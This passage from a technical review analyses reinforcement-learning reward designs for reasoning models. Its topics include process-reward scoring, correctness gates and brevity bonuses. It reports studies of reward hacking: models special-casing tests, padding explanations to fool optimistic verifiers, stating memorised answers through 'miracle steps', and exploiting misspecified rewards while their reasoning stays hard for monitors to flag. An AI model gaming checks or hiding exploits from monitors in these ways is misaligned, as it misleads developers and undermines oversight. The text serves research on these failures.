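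*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) found that 45.6% of the problems in the MATH dataset produced no reward for a 1.5-billion-parameter model before training, and 39.9% still produced none after one pass through the data. On DAPO-MATH, a harder set, the share fell only from 82.9% to 78.2%. A 7-billion-parameter model did little better.

VeriGate uses process scores only for these groups:

1. The policy writes a group of responses and the verifier marks them.
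2. If some are right and some wrong, the update is ordinary GRPO and ignores the process scores. If all are right, there is no update from the reward.
3. If all are wrong, a process reward model, which is a network trained to judge single steps, gives each step $k$ of response $i$ a score $r_{i,k}$.
4. Each step $j$ is credited with its own score and those of all later steps in the same response, $c_{i,j} = \sum_{k \ge j} r_{i,k}$.
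5. The algorithm subtracts the mean of these sums over all steps in the group and divides by their standard deviation. Every token in a step gets the resulting advantage.

VeriGate is close to the reverse of a correctness gate. It uses process scores only when there are no right answers to learn from, whereas ReCode uses them only for right answers. The verifier's scores still determine the reward in any group where they differ between responses.

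Agrawal and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH and tested it on six sets of problems. The table includes two of them and the average over all six:

| Training | AMC | MATH-500 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, correctness only | 15.1% | 39.8% | 24.8% |
| Dr. GRPO, correctness only | 15.7% | 44.4% | 26.6% |
| One process score per response, no verifier | 3.6% | 14.2% | 10.0% |
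| The same score, only in all-wrong groups | 25.3% | 39.6% | 26.7% |
| Step scores, no verifier | 7.2% | 34.0% | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.7% | 41.6% | 27.8% |

The clearest result is that replacing the verifier with process scores hurts training. When the reward was a single process score per response, that score rose rapidly during training while correctness stayed nearly flat. One of the resulting answers, to a problem about nested circles and squares, had neatly numbered steps and a high score but reached the wrong ratio. Using the same score only in groups where every response was wrong raised average accuracy from 10.0% to 26.7%. However, the versions without this restriction had no correctness reward, so they don't show the effect of adding process scores to one.

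The evidence that VeriGate improves on plain GRPO is weaker. Agrawal and colleagues report gains of about 20% for the smaller model and 12% for the larger, but these are averages of the relative gains on each test. Average accuracy rose by 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points. About 70% of the smaller model's gain came from AMC, and on the other five tests Dr. GRPO, which uses no process scores, did slightly better than VeriGate. Most of the larger model's 12% gain comes from AIME, where accuracy rose from 6.67% to 10.00%, which is one more correct answer on a test of 30 problems.

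It is also unclear whether the process scores helped with the problems that motivated them. On what appear to be the hardest training problems, the model trained with VeriGate was right 1.6% of the time and the one trained only on process scores 1.7%. A second process reward model that was not used in training gave VeriGate's reasoning a much higher average score (0.142 against 0.033), so the reasoning may have been better, but it did not lead to more correct answers.

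All-wrong groups come mostly from hard problems, where process reward models tend to be least reliable. Agrawal and colleagues found that the scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH-500 but much less well on DAPO-MATH, where many correct solutions scored low. This might also explain why Tu and colleagues saw a small loss from learning in all-wrong groups. But their judge, problems and group size all differed, so the two results do not directly contradict each other.

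### Paying for extra steps

VeriGate's formula also favours responses with more steps. Suppose a group contains one wrong answer with ten steps and another with four, and every step scores 0.5. The first step of each response is credited with the sum of that response's scores, which is 5 for the long one and 2 for the short one. The resulting advantages are +1.88 and −0.23, so training makes the long response's first step more likely even though it scored no higher. *DeepSeekMath* avoids this in its process reward version of GRPO by normalising the step scores before adding them up, so that an average step adds nothing.

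Agrawal and colleagues prove that VeriGate's advantages stay the same if all the sums $c_{i,j}$ for a problem rise by the same amount, and they present this as protection against reward hacking. But a stylistic habit is more likely to raise each step's score. If it adds 0.1 per step, the first sum rises by 1.0 in a ten-step response and by only 0.4 in a four-step response, so the proof does not apply.

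Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026) address the incentive to write long, plausible reasoning in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*. They examined about 84,000 existing responses to questions from MMLU-Pro. Each line of reasoning was labeled 1 if it was good and −1 if it was poor, and a correct final answer added 1. If the reward is simply the sum of these values, a wrong answer with twelve good lines scores 12, compared with 6 for a correct answer with five good lines. In 3.2% of cases, a wrong response had the highest total for its question.

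One of their remedies subtracts the response's average line score from each line:

$$F'_t = F_t - \bar{F}.$$

The adjusted scores sum to zero over the response, so its total reward depends only on whether the answer is right. If a wrong answer has three lines labelled 1, 1 and −1, subtracting their average of 0.33 gives adjusted scores of 0.67, 0.67 and −1.33. The last line is still penalized, but adding more good lines does not raise the total reward.

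In ordinary GRPO, which gives every token in a response the same advantage, this adjustment would cancel the process reward and leave only the 0/1 reward. It can help only those algorithms that credit steps separately, as VeriGate does. It also prevents the process reward from favouring one correct answer over another, which is what ReCode used its process reward to do.

Forbes and colleagues prove that their methods leave the best possible policy unchanged, but a model that is far from that policy could still learn bad habits during training. They tested the methods only on the totals of existing responses and did not train a model with them.

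### Making success more common instead

A developer can also keep the hard gate and make correct answers less rare. Tu and colleagues did this with hints in their main experiment. During training, the prompt included solutions to the first two parts of each problem, and the model had to solve the third. At test time, it got no hints. After training with hints taken from the reference solutions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 21 of the 46 test problems on average, compared with 14 after training without hints. A general model of the same size, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, went from 9 to 19 with these hints, and to 16 with hints that o3-mini wrote.

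These gains are much larger than the difference between the gates. They seem to come from the content of the hints, because hints from unrelated problems made almost no difference. Before training, reference hints raised the general model's accuracy from about 21% to about 30%. If all the problems were equally hard, the share of groups with two wrong answers would fall from 62% to 49%, so the model would have more groups to learn from without any change to the gate.

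Another option is for the verifier to give partial credit. Fan and colleagues tried a reward of 1 for passing all tests, −0.3 for failing some, −0.6 for code that crashed and −1 for code that did not compile. Unlike a process score, this reward depends only on what the program does when it runs. Adding it to their gated reward raised accuracy on LiveCodeBench from 25.3% to 27.1% after 400 steps. These scores are consistent with a test of 166 problems, which would make the gain three problems. On the hard problems, where partial credit should matter most, accuracy fell from 9.7% to 6.9%, a loss of two problems.

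This kind of credit cannot distinguish between two failures of the same type. It also has to measure something close to the real goal. A graded score alone does not prevent a collapse, as Verma's run with only the F1 reward shows.

Verma also recommends training on worked solutions first, so that the model solves some problems before reinforcement learning begins. None of these studies compares gated training with and without such a warm-up. Tu and colleagues tested training on worked solutions in place of reinforcement learning. The general model then solved 15 of the 46 problems, more than after reinforcement learning without hints but fewer than after reinforcement learning with them. In ReCode, the same kind of training lowered the coding model's average from 50.4% to 39.1%, so a warm-up could do harm if the solutions don't suit the model.

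Verma also suggests starting with easier problems. This should help for the same reason that hints do, but Verma offers no experiment that isolates its effect on a gated reward.

Verma proposes combining these ideas in a schedule, with a soft gate while the model rarely succeeds and a hard gate once it sometimes does. This too is untested advice. VeriGate does something similar automatically, using process scores less as the number of all-wrong groups falls. Both approaches tighten the gate during training. None of the studies discussed here loosened a hard gate partway through a run. Doing so would mean relying on process scores where they are least trustworthy, because the groups that still had no correct answer would come from the hardest problems.

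## What a correctness gate cannot detect

A correctness gate relies on the verifier to pass only the kind of response the developer wanted. But the verifier checks only a final answer or the results of some tests, so a lucky guess, a remembered answer, or code written to satisfy those particular tests can also pass. Such a response earns the correctness reward and becomes eligible for the brevity bonus.

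With $w = 0.3$ and a brevity score of 1 for short responses and 0 for long ones, a short exploit that passes the check earns 1.3 and a long honest solution that passes earns 1.0. A plain correctness reward would give both 1.0. Because of group normalisation, the bonus favours the exploit most strongly when every response passes and the model seems to have mastered the problem. The bonus can also favour exploits that pass less often than honest solutions. If honest solutions pass 60% of the time and exploits 50%, the plain reward is higher on average for honest solutions, but with the bonus exploits average 0.65 and honest solutions 0.60.

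### Right answers from unsound reasoning

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, examined a small model, Qwen3-4B, after training that rewarded only final answers. Four annotators looked at 131 cases where the model reached the right answer through unsound reasoning, and sorted them into six types. The most common, with 34 cases, was applying an operation without checking that it is allowed, such as dividing by $x$ when $x$ might be zero. In 15 cases the error didn't affect the answer, as when a model gets the sign of $x$ wrong but the question asks for $|x|$.

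The 21 "miracle steps" are more troubling. In each, the model writes invalid or disconnected steps and then suddenly states the right result. On one problem about unknown functions, it tried two candidates that failed, stated the correct pair without deriving it, checked it for $n = 1$ and declared it the only solution.

To find out where such answers come from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. Answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the right one 6.4% of the time. The model's 64 answers included the right one for 83% of problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for the other types of flaw. Mang and colleagues consider memorised answers a likely contributor, although with so few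 miracle steps the difference may amount to about four cases.

Their model had no length reward. With one, it would get more reward for recalling an answer than for deriving it.

Mang and colleagues trained a model with a reward that scored its reasoning as well as its answer, using a rubric for each problem. The share of AIME 2024 problems for which at least one of 1,024 attempts was both right and sound rose to 62.6%, from 26.7% with the answer-only reward, and miracle steps became 71% less common. The gap between the share of problems solved and the share solved soundly narrowed less, from 31.2 to 21.3 percentage points.

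Larger models also reach right answers through faulty reasoning. Mang and colleagues tested four of them on 32 questions, chosen because every right answer they had checked from the small model was unsound. GPT-5 used faulty reasoning in 4 of its 29 right answers, and o4-mini in 12 of its 25. These rates are probably higher than usual because of how the questions were chosen.

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, studied harder problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. A panel of language models checked whether each solution had replaced the derivation that the problem was meant to test with a search, a guess or a recalled formula. The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% to competition problems and 37.4% to problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of questions at the frontier of expert knowledge. On the competition and Humanity's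 Last Exam problems, GPT-4.1 had the highest share of right answers flagged, at 44.1%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest, at 8.2%.

These rates are rough, since the panel agreed with human experts on only about 75% of solutions. It missed 39% of the shortcuts that the experts found and flagged 17% of the solutions they considered clean. Ren and colleagues conclude that their rates are lower bounds, but this does not follow from the two error rates alone. A detector with these error rates would overestimate the share of shortcuts whenever the true share was below about 30%. A separate correction for how they chose the sample supports their conclusion better. For the three strongest models in that sample, the correction raised an earlier detector's estimates to about 37% in mathematics, 22% in physics and 38% in chemistry.

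The definition of a shortcut is also debatable. One problem asked for six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, tested nearby odd numbers and found the primes. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it bypasses the intended number theory. But every whole number has only one prime factorisation, so primes with the right product must be the correct answer. This solution would satisfy a developer who wanted the primes, but not one who wanted the model to learn number theory. A verifier that compares answers would reward it in either case.

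Ren and colleagues also told three models to avoid shortcuts and to abstain if they could not solve a problem rigorously. With the strictest instruction, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. Right answers that the panel judged sound fell from 34.7% to 31.3%, so more than half of the drop in accuracy came from fewer shortcuts, but the models also produced fewer sound solutions.

It is unclear whether reinforcement learning causes these shortcuts. Ren and colleagues call the link a hypothesis, and their comparison of model versions does not settle it, because successive versions differ in many ways besides the amount of reinforcement learning. The share of flagged solutions fell with each new version of GPT and Gemini that they tested. In the Claude Opus line, it fell from 50.3% to 20.4% over three versions and then rose to 35.2%.

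### Does rewarding answers favour sound reasoning anyway?

Wen and colleagues argue that rewarding correct answers also favors sound reasoning on average, as long as sound chains of thought reach the right answer more often than unsound ones ($\alpha > \beta$ in the earlier notation). Their theorem applies only to large groups of sampled responses that contain both right and wrong answers.

They also tested this by having a language model judge the reasoning of Qwen2.5-32B before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the trained model solved more problems with sound reasoning, even when both models had 1,024 attempts. The advantage was less clear on easier tests and absent on Minerva, which has many physics questions.

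The condition $\alpha > \beta$ fails when an exploit passes more often than honest code. If a program that special-cases the tests always passes and honest code passes 60% of the time, the theorem's formula gives honest code a negative advantage. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the condition may not always hold, and that training could then reinforce biases that happen to produce right answers.

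Even when its conditions hold, the theorem covers only the average unsound chain. Suppose that half of the model's chains are sound, 40% contain ordinary mistakes and 10% state a remembered answer:

| Kind of reasoning | Share of chains | Chance of a right answer | Expected advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 50% | 90% | +0.63 |
| Ordinary mistake | 40% | 10% | −1.00 |
| Remembered answer | 10% | 100% | +0.83 |

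Unsound chains are right only 28% of the time overall, so the theorem applies and sound reasoning becomes more common at first. But training reinforces each remembered answer more than each sound derivation. As ordinary mistakes disappear, remembered answers make up a growing share of the unsound chains, and $\beta$ rises towards 100%. It eventually exceeds $\alpha$, and training then favours remembering over reasoning. Wen and colleagues expect $\beta$ to fall during training, which is reasonable if most unsound chains are ordinary mistakes.

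If sound reasoning always led to an accepted answer, a remembered answer could at best earn the same reward. If the rewards were equal, plain GRPO would favour neither, but a brevity bonus given only for accepted answers would favour the remembered one because it is shorter. The theorem does not cover that bonus. Wen and colleagues use the same argument, with "long" and "short" in place of "sound" and "unsound", to explain why answer-only training lengthens responses, whereas a brevity bonus encourages shorter ones.

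The theorem also stops applying on easy problems, where every answer in a group is correct. Wen and colleagues repeated the training of the 32-billion-parameter model. After 180 steps, it answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of those responses still contained flawed reasoning. The correctness reward cannot remove these flaws when the whole group is correct, and a gated length reward selects responses by length, whether or not their reasoning is sound.

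### Verifiers that accept too much

A verifier that makes random mistakes weakens a gate without defeating it. Suppose that it accepts a share $\varepsilon$ of wrong answers at random, that long reasoning succeeds with probability $p$, and that short guesses are never right. With the same brevity scores as before, guessing earns more on average when

$$\varepsilon(1 + w) > p + (1-p)\,\varepsilon, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p < \frac{w\,\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

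At $w = 0.3$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, guessing earns more reward than long reasoning only on problems that long reasoning solves less than 3.3% of the time. Without a gate, the limit would be 33%. If the verifier instead rejects right answers at random, it reduces the reward for both by the same proportion, so it doesn't change which one earns more.

Systematic mistakes are more dangerous because a model can learn to cause them. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) introduces a task for measuring this exactly. A program decides whether to allow or block an AI agent's action based on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. The model has to explain the decision by naming the features that mattered. There are only 124,416 possible cases, so the researchers could compute which features really mattered in each one and score every explanation against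 them.

They trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with different verifiers, tracking the exact score throughout:

| Verifier used in training | What it rewards | Its own score at the end | Exact score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Naming the features that mattered and no others | 0.871 | 0.731 → 0.871 |
| Sufficiency | Naming enough features to settle the decision | 0.940 | 0.731 → 0.667 |
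| Recall only | Naming the features that mattered, with no penalty for extras | 0.974 | 0.731 → 0.692 |
| Decision only | Stating the right decision | 1.000 | 0.731 → 0.714 |

The sufficiency and recall verifiers are optimistic, meaning they score explanations above their true quality on average. Neither penalises irrelevant features, and the model learned to pad its explanations with them. In one case it named eight features when three determined the decision. A length reward might not have prevented this, because under the sufficiency verifier the number of features grew while the word count stayed ordinary.

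The verifier that checked only the decision is the closest to an ordinary correctness reward. Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues found that it preferred the worse of two explanations 50.4% of the time, no better than chance, compared with 20.8% for the sufficiency verifier. It still did less damage, because the model nearly always stated the right decision. Every response in a group therefore got the same reward, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

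Training with the sufficiency verifier produced a lower exact score than training with the exact verifier in all ten repetitions with other models and settings. The difference exceeded two standard errors in seven of them. The size of the difference varied a good deal, and explaining access rules is a narrow task, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its strength.

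Arunkumar and colleagues also cite an experiment by Mitsuhashi and colleagues, who added random errors to a verifier for grade-school mathematics and found that rejecting correct answers did more harm than accepting incorrect ones. The two results are compatible because a model can learn to pad an explanation but not to trigger a random error.

### Can people still monitor the reasoning?

A developer may also want to read the reasoning, or have another model read it, to catch misbehaviour that the answer does not reveal. Researchers call reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, and monitorable if a reader can tell from it that, for example, a misleading hint changed the answer. A correctness gate checks neither property. Among correct responses, the brevity bonus favours those that leave more out. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, lists length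 penalties among the reasons to expect monitorability to decline.

The evidence so far is mixed. *Side effects of length penalty in RL*, an informal research write-up, trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with a gated penalty almost identical to Arora and Zanette's, then gave it multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that pointed to one option. When the hint changed the model's answer, the reasoning counted as faithful only if the model stated there that its answer depended on the hint. Faithfulness rose as the penalty shortened the model's reasoning. Shorter responses explained only part of the rise, because the trained model was also more faithful at a given length.

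Arora and Zanette reported the opposite, but they searched for keywords and so counted any mention of the hint as faithful. By that standard, a model that writes "the professor says A, but I should think for myself" and then answers A is faithful. Under the write-up's stricter definition, faithfulness also rose with the penalty in Arora and Zanette's own models.

The mathematics problems used in training contained no hints, so the penalty never rewarded the model for hiding one. A harder test would apply the penalty while the model is learning to exploit something.

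The same penalty made the model more likely to take shortcuts. When asked to count the spelling mistakes in a 2,500-token text that contained one, the original model checked word by word and was right 94% of the time. After training, it was right 84% of the time, and in half of its failures it judged whole paragraphs at once and found no mistakes. Although the gate withheld the bonus from wrong answers throughout training, the habit of skimming carried over to a task where it caused errors.

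Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, compared three ways of shortening reasoning in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. These were a fixed cut-off, a target length stated in the prompt, and the one-sided gate of *Kimi k1.5*. They measured faithfulness by asking other models to predict the trained model's answers to related questions, with and without its reasoning. If $a_{\text{cot}}$ and $a_{\text{no}}$ are the shares of correct predictions in the two cases, the score is

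$$\frac{a_{\text{cot}} - a_{\text{no}}}{1 - a_{\text{no}}},$$

the fraction of the possible improvement that the reasoning provides.

The faithfulness score fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings. With the *Kimi k1.5* reward, Qwen3-4B's reasoning became 75% shorter and its score fell from 32.7% to 23.0%, while Qwen3-8B's became 65% shorter and its score rose from 29.8% to 33.1%. Scores fell mainly because the models answered the same question less consistently across attempts, which no explanation can make up for. Changes in faithfulness tracked changes in consistency much more closely than changes in length.

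The shortened reasoning remained mostly monitorable. It still acknowledged misleading influences about as often as before, except under very heavy compression. An acknowledgement may need only one sentence, so a model can cut much of its reasoning without dropping the acknowledgement. Lewis-Lim and colleagues did not compare gated and ungated versions of the same reward, so their results do not show whether a gate helps.

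Ordinary training can make reasoning easier to monitor. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small models with rewards for accuracy and format only. Their monitorability score, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of influenced answers that a monitor caught multiplied by the share of other answers that it correctly left alone. The score rose by 0.06 to 0.17 within the first 300 steps, depending on the training data, and rose most with instruction-following data. Later gains were smaller, and training on mathematics alone brought a slight decline. The early figures use the best score reached in those 300 steps, so they probably overstate the typical gain.

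In a further test, the smaller model was more monitorable when trained with a tighter limit on response length. Its average score was 0.36 with a limit of 4,096 tokens and 0.29 with 8,192. This is evidence against the idea that shorter reasoning is always harder to monitor, but a length limit, unlike a brevity bonus, does not reward a model for ever shorter responses. Xiong and colleagues also warn that the gains may be partly superficial, because the more monitorable models paid more attention to the prompt, which contains the test's hints, and less to their own reasoning when they wrote the answer.

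Monitoring is least reliable when the reward itself is wrong, which is when it is most needed alongside a gate. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three models with rewards that contradicted the stated task, for example by rewarding only responses that exceeded a word limit in the prompt. The models learned to earn these rewards, but their reasoning mostly continued to discuss the task as stated, even though nobody had trained them to hide anything. A monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the responses that exploited the reward.

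Yan and Hewitt improved detection by having a language model describe what the reward favoured, based on training responses, and adding that description to the prompt during training. The models began to mention the real reward in their reasoning, and monitorability rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. But their rewards were more perverse than most real mistakes. In the programming task, code earned the reward only if it passed some tests and failed others, whereas an ordinary incomplete set of tests would also reward correct code.
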